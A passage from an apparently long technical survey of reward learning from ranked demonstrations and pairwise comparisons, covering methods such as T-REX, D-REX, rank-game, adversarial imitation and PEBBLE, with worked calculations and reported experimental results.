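The researchers then showed the Atari demonstrations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw two videos side by side and a short description of the game. They collected six answers per pair, took the majority answer, and dropped pairs without a clear winner, which left between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs. The remaining labels agreed with the true scores between 63% and 88% of the time in seven games, and 59% of the time in Enduro, barely better than guessing.

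T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed in Hero, as before, and in Pong and Enduro, where it had succeeded with correct rankings. Its Enduro score fell from 587 to almost zero. In Beam Rider, 37% of the labels were wrong, yet the score was slightly higher than with a perfect ranking. A constant reward also does well in Beam Rider, so this result is weak evidence of how many errors the method can tolerate. Seaquest is more informative. With 80% of its labels correct, T-REX scored 655 there, against 600 for the best demonstration.

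### Rankings that need no labeller

The order in which a learner produced its demonstrations can also serve as a ranking, because a learner that improves with practice should do better in later runs. Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent produced them, ignoring their returns. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX again beat the best demonstration in every set. With the stronger Ant set, it covered only 1.3 units, compared with 7.3 with the correct ranking and 54.6 for the best demonstration.

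Ranking demonstrations by time order is misleading when the learner stops improving, gets worse for a while, or changes its goal. It also requires recordings of the whole learning process, but many collections of demonstrations contain only the finished skill.

D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced later in 2019, makes its own ranking by adding noise to a policy. It first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone at several noise levels. At level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. On Atari, D-REX trained a clone on ten demonstrations and ran it 20 times at each of five noise levels. These 100 runs form 4,950 pairs, of which 4,000 have different noise levels and therefore a label.

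A simple calculation shows why noise should lower quality. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are so many actions that a random choice is almost never the best one. Over a run of T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

T × [1 − β(1 − ε)]

For a run of 1,000 steps and β = 0.6, this gives 400 mistakes without noise, 700 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 when every action is random. If the clone is hardly better than random, β is near zero and the noise levels no longer separate good runs from bad.

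D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks without any human ranking. It scored 95 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 59, and 248 in Enduro, where the best scored 134. The exception was Pong, which D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average, while the best demonstration had won by 14. On Hopper it beat the demonstrator, but adversarial imitation did better. Tien and colleagues later found that, on a simulated reaching task, ranked runs made with noise were at least as useful as runs saved from a learning agent.

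The assumption that more noise leads to worse play failed in some games even at low noise levels. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone without noise may never press it. Brown and colleagues therefore used at least 2% noise on Atari. They also added runs in which the agent did nothing and ranked them last, because otherwise some agents sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. Ranking inaction last relies on the programmer knowing that inaction is bad, and it would be harmful in a task where waiting is the safest choice.

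*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that the noise assumption may not hold in more complex domains. It instead uses demonstrations from people of varying skill and infers each person's expertise. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent demonstrators who are limited by what they can physically show, and learns a measure of progress from states alone. It describes T-REX and D-REX as methods for recovering near-optimal behaviour already hidden in the data. That description does not fit the Breakout results, in which T-REX achieved almost seven times the score of its best demonstration.

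### When the ranking teaches the wrong cause

A ranking shows which runs are better but not why. In the example of the three robot runs, the fastest robot may also lean forward the most. A reward for leaning then explains the ranking as well as a reward for distance does, but a policy trained on it may fall over. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and compares it to a video game in which the coin always lies at the right-hand end, so an agent learns to run right instead of collecting the coin.

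Tien and colleagues, whose accurate reward models produced failing robot-arm policies, tested this weakness under favourable conditions. They made 324 runs by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does, and labelled every pair with the true reward. Poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures. On the reaching task, the failed policy had a return of 45 under the learned reward, compared with 3 for a policy trained on the true reward, but its true return was lower, at −43 compared with −6.

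The failed policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the recorded runs, higher speed was weakly correlated with higher reward. The reward model extended this correlation to speeds well outside those runs, and the high speeds made the error large. When the researchers removed joint angles and speeds from the model's inputs, performance improved drastically. This fix requires knowing in advance which inputs are irrelevant, and it does not help when the misleading input is also necessary, such as the position of the spoon in the feeding task.

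Leaving out a relevant input also hurts performance. In one version of the feeding task, the reward model received no information about the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

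Wrong labels made the problem worse, and the usual accuracy test did not reveal this. Tien and colleagues simulated people who choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. In the sets where they counted the errors, the simulated people mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. The reward models still predicted new comparisons at least as accurately as models trained on perfect labels, but the policies trained on them were far worse. T-REX had tolerated many more errors on Hopper, so the 15% figure can't be assumed to hold for other tasks.

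HalfCheetah helps explain the difference because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly as an input. With 780 comparisons, Tien and colleagues found the same confusion as on the other tasks, but with 52,326 the learned reward was higher for the better policy. Scratching an itch depends on contact, force and movement together, and neither more comparisons nor a larger network solved the problem there. Outperforming the demonstrations is therefore most plausible when doing more of the same is better, as with running speed.

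### Being cautious where comparisons are missing

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that learning from a fixed set of comparisons can produce a bad policy even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The standard method finds the reward that makes the observed choices most probable (the maximum-likelihood reward) and then picks the policy that maximizes it, without accounting for how much evidence supports each part of the reward.

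The example has a single state and four actions, here named A to D. Two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1. People compare A with B many times and B with C only once. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them determine the second weight accurately. The estimate of the first weight depends on the single comparison of B with C.

C is better than B by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model people still choose B 27% of the time. If they choose B, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes the first weight as large as the limits on the weights allow. The table shows this for 10,000 comparisons of A with B, with answers at their expected frequencies. The last column gives the lowest reward still plausible at roughly 95% confidence.

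| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| B | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The policy based directly on the estimates chooses A, one of the two bad actions. More comparisons of A with B do not help, because they provide no information about the first weight. Zhu and colleagues proved that in this example the average loss stays above 0.1 however large the data set is.

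Their remedy is a pessimistic policy, chosen by judging each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons and taking the one that scores highest. In the table, it picks D, the best action. Its loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the loss. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, while the ordinary policy's did not.

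No comparison in the data includes D, but a pessimistic method still selects it because comparing A with B measures the feature that makes D good. The method can therefore choose behaviour that is absent from the data, provided that the comparisons cover the features that behaviour depends on. If they do not cover the features of the best policy, the guarantee is weak.

With a neural network, the features are not known in advance, and calculating the lowest plausible reward is no longer practical. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations, such as a penalty that keeps the new policy close to an earlier one. Tien and colleagues had tried a related idea on their robot tasks. They trained a second network to recognize behaviour unlike the recorded runs and subtracted a penalty for such behaviour from the learned reward. None of the penalty strengths they tried helped, and performance became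 even worse because the second network stayed fixed during training, so the policy could exploit its errors as well as those of the reward model.

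## Imitation as a game between a reward and a policy: rank-game

In adversarial imitation, the network that scores the policy's behaviour trains for as long as the policy does, unlike the fixed second network in Tien and colleagues' experiment, so each new batch of behaviour helps to correct it. Adversarial imitation usually learns only from demonstrations. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-game, which extends it to comparisons between imperfect behaviours.

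### Two networks with opposite aims

The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Besides the policy, it trains a discriminator, a network that takes a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that they came from the expert rather than the learner. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the training as a loop:

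1. The policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the resulting states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains to distinguish this behaviour from the expert's.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using a reward such as −ln(1 − D(s, a)).

The two networks are the players in a game with the objective

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[ ln D(s, a) ] + E_π[ ln(1 − D(s, a)) ]

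where E_expert is the average over the expert's states and actions, and E_π is the average over the learner's. The best discriminator for a given policy outputs the expert's share of the visits to each state and action. If the expert takes an action in some state three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the expert takes it a third as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. The policy therefore shifts towards what the expert does more often, until D is 0.5 everywhere.

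Sikchi and colleagues write the family of such methods in a more general form:

min over π, max over f:  E_expert[ f(s, a) ] − E_π[ f(s, a) ]

Here f is any reward function from an allowed set. The reward player chooses the f that makes the gap in return between expert and learner as wide as possible, and the policy player changes its behaviour to close the gap. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner behaves like the expert except that it spends 10% of its time in states the expert never visits. The reward player gives these states 0 and the expert's states 1, for a gap of 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap in return is 10 out of a maximum of 100. If the true reward is in the allowed set, the learner's return under it is at most 10 below the expert's.

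This objective contains only one comparison, which ranks the expert above the learner. Microsoft Research's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* says the method has "no notion of ordering over other behaviors". Adding more gaps to the objective does not solve the problem. If behaviour A ranks between the learner and the expert, the gap from the learner to A and the gap from A to the expert add up to the gap from the learner to the expert, so A cancels out and has no effect on the reward.

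### A loss with fixed targets

Rank-game replaces the widest possible gap with a gap of a chosen size, k. It keeps a set of ranked pairs, in which each behaviour is a collection of the states, or of the states and actions, that some policy visited. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm adds a pair that ranks this behaviour below the expert's.
2. The reward model trains to output 0 for everything in the worse behaviour of each pair and k for everything in the better one.
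3. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience, improves the policy under the new reward.

For each pair, the loss in the second step is

loss = E_worse[ R(s, a)² ] + E_better[ (R(s, a) − k)² ]

When both behaviours visit the same state, its learned reward falls between their two targets. With k = 10, a state that the expert visits nine times as often as the learner gets a reward of 9, and a state that both visit equally often gets 5. This reward is k times the output of GAIL's best discriminator, so with one comparison the new loss provides the same information as GAIL's. The two losses differ when there is a third behaviour, A. If A ranks above the learner and below the expert, the states that only A visits have a target of 10 in one pair and 0 in the other, so the reward model gives them 5.

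The loss sets a target for every state, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the total reward over a segment. The per-state targets give the reward model more to learn from, but the target is 0 even for the good opening of a run that later fails, unless better runs pass through the same states. The framework also allows other losses, and with a Bradley–Terry loss and recorded runs only, it reduces to T-REX.

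### Three sources of comparisons

The comparison between expert and learner requires no labelling, because the method assumes that the expert is better.

Rank-game can generate further comparisons by mixing a worse run with a better one. It treats each run as a table of numbers, with one row per time step, and takes a weighted average of the two tables. The mixture's target is the same weighted average of the two runs' targets, which are 0 for the worse run and k for the better one. With k = 10, a mixture weighted three quarters towards the better run has a target of 7.5. In the experiments, Sikchi and colleagues used five mixtures per pair and a curved scale that rises fastest near the worse run. The same mixture would have a target of about 8.3 on that scale.

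The mixtures add no new information about the task, and their ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the observed quantities. Suppose a robot passes a post on the left in the worse run and on the right in the better one. The halfway mixture goes straight into the post, yet it has a higher target than the worse run. The mixtures are meant to make the reward rise smoothly between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, so that small improvements in the policy slightly increase its reward. Sikchi and colleagues found that the mixtures made learning steadier and faster, but rated their contribution as relatively small.

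The remaining source is a set of recorded runs that a person, or a program with access to the true reward, ranks before training. Rank-game ranks the expert above all of them. Unlike the mixtures, these rankings can provide information that is missing from the expert's run, for instance that touching a door handle without turning it is better than missing it.

### Training the reward on recent or on all behaviour

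The two networks can learn at different speeds. Sikchi and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a move assuming the follower will make the best reply. In the policy-led version, the reward model trains almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour alone, and the policy then takes a few steps. In the reward-led version, the reward model trains on the behaviour of every policy so far. Since each round adds only a little to this data, the reward changes slowly while the policy adapts to it.

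The researchers tested both versions on Hopper by changing the task after 100,000 steps. When they switched to demonstrations of hopping backwards, the policy-led version adapted faster, because the reward-led one still had all the old comparisons in its training data. When they made the robot 20% heavier, the reward-led version adapted faster. Its reward model had already learned from a wide range of behaviour which states were good, and the added weight did not change which states those were. One robot is weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation suggests keeping old comparisons when the goal stays the same and dropping them when it changes.

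### How close the policy must come to the expert

Sikchi and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between the expert's return and the learner's once the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither network can improve much:

|J(expert) − J(π)| ≤ [ 4 R_E / (1 − γ) ] × √( [ (1 − γ) e_π + 4 R_max √e_r ] / k )

R_E is the highest reward per step under the expert's unknown reward function, and R_max is the highest the reward model can give. Under the learned reward, e_π is the difference in return between the best possible policy and the learned policy. The term e_r measures how far the ranking loss on a finite sample can differ from its true value.

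If R_E, R_max and k are 1, γ is 0.99 and e_π is 0, the highest possible return is 100 and the bound is 800 times the fourth root of e_r. The learner then loses at most 8 if e_r is 0.00000001 and at most 80 if e_r is 0.0001. When e_r is above about 0.00024, the bound exceeds 100 and is uninformative. Because of the fourth root, halving the bound requires making e_r 16 times smaller. The proof in the appendix has 2e_r where the main statement has e_r, which raises the bounds of 8 and 80 to 9.5 and 95.

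One demonstration is not enough to achieve errors this small. Sikchi and colleagues suggest estimating e_r with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For an expert run of 1,000 states, this gives an e_r of about 0.02, even if we treat the states as independent, and the theorem's bound is then about 300. The theorem therefore cannot explain the good results they got from a single run.

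The theorem shows that if the reward model and the policy are both accurate enough, the learner matches the expert under any bounded reward function that the expert might have had. It does not show that training will reach an equilibrium. It also limits the difference between learner and expert in both directions, so a learner that matches the expert this closely cannot be much better than the expert. Extra rankings may loosen the bound, since they can reduce the effective size of k, and halving k makes the bound 1.41 times larger. Sikchi and colleagues expected easier policy training to compensate for this, and in their experiments the extra rankings did not lower final performance.

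### Walking robots, a door and a pen

For the main experiments, Sikchi and colleagues recorded one run of an expert agent trained on the true reward, and gave each method the states from that run but not the actions. The table shows final scores after two million steps, averaged over five training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. The classical loss is the widest-gap objective, used within rank-game's own training scheme. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the policy-led version and the second is for the reward-led version.

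| Robot | Best of five earlier methods | Classical loss | Rank-game with mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97 | 86, 92 | 87, 99 |
| HalfCheetah | 96 | 91, 97 | 94, 101 |
| Walker | 101 | 76, 94 | 94, 93 |
| Ant | 93 | 82, 78 | 99, 93 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 94, 91 | 97, 94 |

The largest improvement over earlier methods was on Humanoid, the most complex robot, where rank-game scored between 94 and 97 compared with 78. But the same training scheme with the classical loss scored between 91 and 94, so most of this improvement came from other parts of the scheme, such as how often each network updates and the limits on the reward. The choice of loss made more difference on Ant, and an earlier method scored higher than rank-game on Walker.

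Rank-game also needed less experience than the classical loss. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that fitting fixed targets is an easier optimization problem than widening a gap. Needing less experience matters because adversarial imitation requires so much practice in the environment, which *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) still lists as its main drawback.

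These walking experiments used no comparison beyond the assumption that the expert is better. Sikchi and colleagues tested additional rankings on two harder tasks, opening a door with a two-fingered gripper and turning a pen in a robotic hand. No method, including rank-game with mixtures, solved these tasks from expert observations alone, because an untrained policy succeeds so rarely that it gets little guidance. Rank-game solved both tasks when 10 ranked runs were added to the expert observations, while T-REX failed with 10, 20 and 50 ranked runs.

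The researchers drew these runs at random from the training history of an agent that had learned the task from the true reward, and ranked them by that reward rather than by human judgment. Some may therefore come from late in training, when the agent was already competent. Such recordings exist only for tasks that someone has already solved in another way, so the experiment shows that rankings can help with exploration but not that a person could easily supply them.

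On the door task, rank-game still came close to the expert after Sikchi and colleagues flipped up to 60% of the labels on short pieces of the recorded runs. They think this is because the rankings only shape the reward, while the expert's run determines the best policy. If more than half of the labels were really reversed, though, the ranking was misleading overall, and the recorded states may have helped more than their order did.

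Sikchi and colleagues name three limitations of rank-game: it has no mechanism for handling noisy comparisons, the settings that shape the reward must be chosen by hand, and the learned reward is not reusable. The last follows from the simplest form of the loss. Once the learner matches the expert, it visits each state as often as the expert does, so the best reward is k/2 everywhere, and a new policy could learn nothing from it.

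### Comparisons and a moving reward

This dependence on the current policy makes it hard to use comparisons in GAIL and similar methods. The discriminator's scores for two runs change as the policy improves, but a person's judgement that one run is better than the other stays true.

*Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (Baram and Mannor, 2019) reduced the problem by ranking the discriminator's scores. In each state, the reward for an action is the share of available actions that score no higher. If four actions score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The rewards stay the same if all the scores fall without changing order. These comparisons come from the discriminator, so they add no new judgement of quality. The method also requires a list of possible actions, which a robot with continuous joint torques does not have.

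Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, instead made the reward independent of the learner. Their network estimates φ, the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's probability of an action to the expert's. The learner's probability is known, so subtracting φ from its logarithm gives the logarithm of the expert's probability, which is the corrected reward. If the expert takes an action 40% of the time and the learner 20%, φ is −0.69 and the corrected reward is ln 0.2 + 0.69 = −0.92. When the learner also reaches 40%, φ rises to 0, but the corrected reward is still ln 0.4, or −0.92.

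They add up this corrected reward over each run in a comparison and penalize the network only if the preferred run has the lower total. The usual Bradley–Terry loss worked less well because it keeps pushing the totals apart even when their order is right, which made training unstable when the two runs were similar. Performance was also poor without the correction.

The researchers tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted labeller. The table gives success rates for opening a window, alongside the number of comparisons added every 5,000 steps.

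| Demonstrations | No comparisons | 1 comparison | 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% | 98% |
| 1 expert | 55% | 77% | 97% |
| 1 imperfect | 7% | 75% | 100% |
| 9 imperfect | 28% | 92% | 95% |

On average, the demonstrators who produced the imperfect runs could not complete the task. A policy that imitated one of these runs almost never succeeded, but adding a single comparison every 5,000 steps raised the success rate to 75%, about as high as with an expert run. With 20 comparisons, demonstrations made little difference. Demonstrations are therefore most useful when labels are scarce, and comparisons when the demonstrator is weak.

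### Changing what the learner imitates

Another approach uses comparisons to improve the demonstrations the discriminator learns from, rather than to change the discriminator itself. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, fit an ordinary reward model to a few comparisons and weight each demonstration by exp(return / β), where the return comes from this reward model. With β = 1, demonstrations with returns of 3, 2 and 0 get 71%, 26% and 4% of the weight. A larger β makes the weights more equal, which is safer if the reward model is inaccurate but gives bad demonstrations more weight.

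Adversarial imitation trains the policy to match the weighted demonstrations. The policy never trains on this reward directly, because a model fitted to so few comparisons may be wrong about new behaviour. The algorithm periodically adds the learner's recent runs to the demonstrations, favouring those with high predicted returns. The demonstrations therefore improve during training, and the learner can surpass the original demonstrators. Cao and colleagues report that, with few comparisons, the method improves on competing methods by an average of 73.2% on simulated walking tasks.

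*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which drops the discriminator and turns all feedback into rankings. (This Brown is not the developer of T-REX.) LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above all of the learner's behaviour and failed demonstrations below it, then adds comparisons between the learner's own segments. It trains the reward model to pick each item out of a group containing it and everything ranked below it, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options.

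LEOPARD beat a version of Taranovic and colleagues' method on all four tasks tested, with 16 training runs each and simulated labels. That version lacked the original's initial exploration phase and its method of choosing questions. When the total amount of feedback was held roughly constant, demonstrations alone worked best on Ant and on a lunar landing task, while adding comparisons helped on HalfCheetah. LEOPARD, rank-game and GAIL all rank demonstrations above all of the learner's behaviour, which becomes incorrect once the learner outperforms the demonstrator.

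Adding automatic comparisons with the learner's behaviour can also make a fixed set of human comparisons more useful. *Online Policy Learning from Offline Preferences* (2024) gives the example of a robot arm that starts far from the object it should push, while every recorded run shows the arm already pushing. A reward model trained on those runs could not rank the learner's early attempts. The paper proposes generating comparisons that favour the recorded behaviour over the learner's.

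A test in simulated traffic also shows the risk of fixed comparisons. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a generator learns from comparisons to produce traffic scenes, and a driving policy trains in them. The driving policy's crash rate was 34.4% without comparisons, 37.8% with comparisons made once at the start, and 25.5% with comparisons renewed during training.

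### Comparing answers instead of judging them singly

Language model researchers have recently revived the game between expert and learner. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trained one model both to write answers and, as a critic, to recognize the expert's answers. Training became unstable when the critic judged answers one at a time. As the learner approaches the expert's level, the critic's judgments become nearly random, and so do the rewards based on them.

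Cai and colleagues therefore showed the critic an expert answer and a learner's answer to the same question and asked it to pick the better one or declare a tie. The critic and the learner both earn a partial reward for a tie, which keeps the rewards stable when the answers are equally good. The method beat the best alternatives that also lacked an automatic answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on harder mathematics. Its poems had a 19.1 percentage point higher win rate against expert poems, with GPT-5 as the judge.

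A critic can still win this game by recognizing the expert's style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all of the learner's text as bad encourages this. It instead labels the learner's reasoning as good when the final answer agrees with the expert's, and adds deliberately corrupted expert reasoning to the bad examples. The critic can then no longer infer the label from authorship, although a wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer is still labelled as good.

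## Needing fewer comparisons: PEBBLE and the choice of what to ask

Rank-game and similar methods save human effort by starting from demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the agent learns its goal only from people's comparisons, so researchers have tried to learn more from each answer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) makes two main changes to the method of Christiano and colleagues. The agent explores on its own before anyone judges its behaviour, and it updates the rewards in its stored experience so that it can keep learning from that experience.

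### Wasted questions and outdated rewards

An untrained policy moves at random. A person comparing two clips of a four-legged robot twitching on the floor has little reason to prefer either one, and either answer gives the reward model little information about walking. A quarter of the comparisons in the 2017 robot experiments were of this kind. Starting from demonstrations avoids the problem, but good demonstrations are often hard to get.

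The other problem is that stored rewards go out of date. Algorithms such as soft actor-critic store every step the agent takes, together with its reward, and train on these steps many times. This greatly reduces the practice an agent needs, but it relies on the reward for a given step staying the same. A learned reward changes whenever people answer more questions. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 for crawling and a later one gives 0.1. If half of the stored crawling steps have the old reward and half have the new one, the network that predicts future rewards will learn from an average reward of 0.45, which matches neither model.

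Christiano and colleagues avoided outdated rewards by using algorithms that learn only from the policy's latest runs and then discard them. These algorithms need many more runs, and Lee and colleagues argue that they therefore need more human feedback too.

### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE starts with exploration and then repeats the other three steps:

1. For 10,000 steps, the agent explores without any human input. It earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
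2. A person compares pairs of one-second clips, and the algorithm fits an ensemble of three reward models to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. The algorithm recalculates the reward of every stored step, including those from the exploration phase, with the new reward model.
4. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on the stored and new experience until the next round of questions. On the walking tasks, this takes 20,000 steps.

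The exploration reward for a state s is

r(s) = ln ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest of the states in memory, and ‖s − s_k‖ is its distance from s. Before rescaling, a state at a distance of 2 earns 0.69, and one at a distance of 0.1 earns −2.3. Maximizing this reward approximately maximizes the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. The robot therefore tries many different movements, which gives the person more varied clips to compare.

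### Results with scripted and human labels

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running robots, with a scripted labeller and ten training runs per task. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the older method with a newer learning algorithm, PPO, but even with 2,100 comparisons it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Adding the exploration phase improved the older method on two of the three robots.

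PEBBLE also matched training with the true reward on six robot-arm tasks, but these took far more comparisons. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 on the four easier tasks, and 25,000 or 50,000 on opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 25,000 answers would take a person 21 to 35 hours.

The human experiments were much smaller. A simulated Hopper robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, while the 2017 experiment used 900, and a four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. Human judgement can be useful even when a reward function exists. The two-legged Walker, trained on the benchmark's reward, achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

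Each of these experiments took at most an hour of human time, but the researchers gave the answers themselves, and the evidence is videos rather than measured success rates. The experiments therefore show that a well-informed person can teach these movements with very few answers, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed.

Lee and colleagues tested which parts of PEBBLE mattered by starting with a version without recalculated rewards or exploration and adding them one at a time, using the four-legged Quadruped and 1,400 scripted comparisons. Recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and raised the final score further. Comparing longer segments worked better than comparing single steps, as in the 2017 experiments. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer segment gives the reward model more context.

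### Choosing which pairs to show

PEBBLE can select its questions in three ways. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. Disagreement sampling, the 2017 rule, picks the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. Entropy sampling picks the pairs for which the predicted chance of either answer is closest to 50%. The last two can conflict. If all three networks in the ensemble predict 50% for a pair, it ranks highest by entropy but lowest by disagreement.

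Unlike these rules, the expected value of information measures how much the answer is expected to improve the policy. It is the average return of the best policy after each possible answer, minus the return of the best policy now. Suppose the agent expects a return of 60 from policy X and 55 from policy Y. A question has two equally likely answers, one of which changes these estimates to 70 and 50, and the other to 50 and 60. The agent would choose X after the first answer and Y after the second, for an average of 65, so the question is worth 5. If the answers instead changed the estimates to 70 and 65 or to 50 and 45, the agent would choose X either way, and the question would be worth nothing even though it taught the agent something about both policies.

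Early methods such as *APRIL* could estimate this value on small problems. For a neural network policy, calculating it exactly would require training a new policy for every possible answer to every candidate pair, so Lee and colleagues used disagreement and entropy as substitutes.

Both substitutes beat random pairs on Quadruped and generally helped on the harder robot-arm tasks, but made no difference on the two simpler walking and running tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, again found an advantage on Quadruped. Choosing pairs that covered as wide a range of states as possible was no better than choosing at random, and it took longer to compute. Asking more questions early in training, as Christiano and colleagues had done, or late in training brought no large gain over asking at a constant rate.

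### When the most informative question is too hard

The algorithm may be unsure which of two clips a person will prefer because it does not yet know what the person wants, or because the clips are nearly identical. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, and people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 halves the range, but hardly anyone could see the difference. A choice between 2 and 8 also halves the range and is far easier to answer.

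Bıyık and colleagues proved that a popular selection rule called volume removal has an extreme version of this problem. The rule looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards, but showing the same clip twice achieves its best possible score. They propose maximizing information gain instead:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

Here H is entropy in bits, and w stands for one candidate set of preferences. The first term measures how unsure the robot is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure a person with known preferences would be. For two identical clips, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. If half of the candidate preferences clearly favour one clip and half the other, the first term is 1 bit, the second is close to 0, and the gain is almost 1 bit.

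Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules with 15 people on driving and ball-tossing simulations and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The method depends on an accurate model of how people choose. These robots needed to learn only the weights of a few known features, and a neural network reward model makes both terms much harder to estimate.

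*DAPPER* (2025) measured how people respond to similar pairs. Participants judged about 60% of pairs indistinguishable when the two policies behaved almost identically. When they did pick a winner, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough. Similar pairs therefore mostly waste people's time if they can decline to choose, and many of these pairs will produce wrong labels if they have to choose.

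A question that ends in a tie can still be useful. In *B-Pref*, entropy and disagreement sampling led to more ties than random sampling on Quadruped, yet the policies scored higher. However, the scripted labeller declared each tie correctly, where a person might have guessed.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses people's "too similar" answers to choose later questions. It trains a network to represent each clip as a point, with clips that people could tell apart far from each other and clips they could not close together. It then favours pairs at distances where people usually gave a clear answer. In tests on nine simulated tasks, each with two scripted labellers that skipped similar pairs, it had the highest average score in 17 of the 18 cases, though some margins were small.

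### Comparing several policies

A single policy tends to produce similar clips once it has settled on a way of moving. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, instead train three policies that share one reward model, and ask people to compare clips from different policies. One policy, the anchor, maximizes the learned reward alone. Each of the others also earns a bonus for being recognizable:

bonus = λ ln q(i | s)

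A discriminator network estimates q(i | s), the probability that policy i was the one that visited state s, and λ sets the size of the bonus. If the discriminator assigns equal probability to all three policies, q is 1/3 and log q is −1.10. If it assigns 90% probability to the correct policy, log q is −0.11. A policy receives the bonus only while its learned return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which discourages behaviour that is merely unusual. After each round of questions, the other policies restart as copies of the anchor, and the bonus stops for 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward.

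Driss and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a maze. Their method trains a population of three policies with a shared reward model, while that of Hu and colleagues asks about the latest behaviour of a single policy. After the same four comparisons, both methods favoured the upper left corner, a dead end. The single policy was still there after 20 comparisons. In the population, one policy found a better route after 12. Comparing its clips with those of the other two corrected the reward model, and by 16 comparisons all three policies followed the better route.

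The advantage depends partly on how the labeller treats similar clips. On Walker, with 100 comparisons, Driss and colleagues used a scripted labeller that answered at random when two returns differed by less than 10%. Their method then achieved a return of about 750, compared with 400 for the method of Hu and colleagues and 350 for PEBBLE. With a perfect labeller, Driss and colleagues' method did about as well as that of Hu and colleagues. No people took part, so the study did not test whether humans find the clips easier to distinguish.

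Driss and colleagues also tried three policies without the bonus, each trained on a different network from an ensemble of reward models. The networks became so similar that the policies behaved alike, and the results were close to those of a single policy. This may also explain why disagreement sampling often helps so little, since the networks' predictions differ only slightly.

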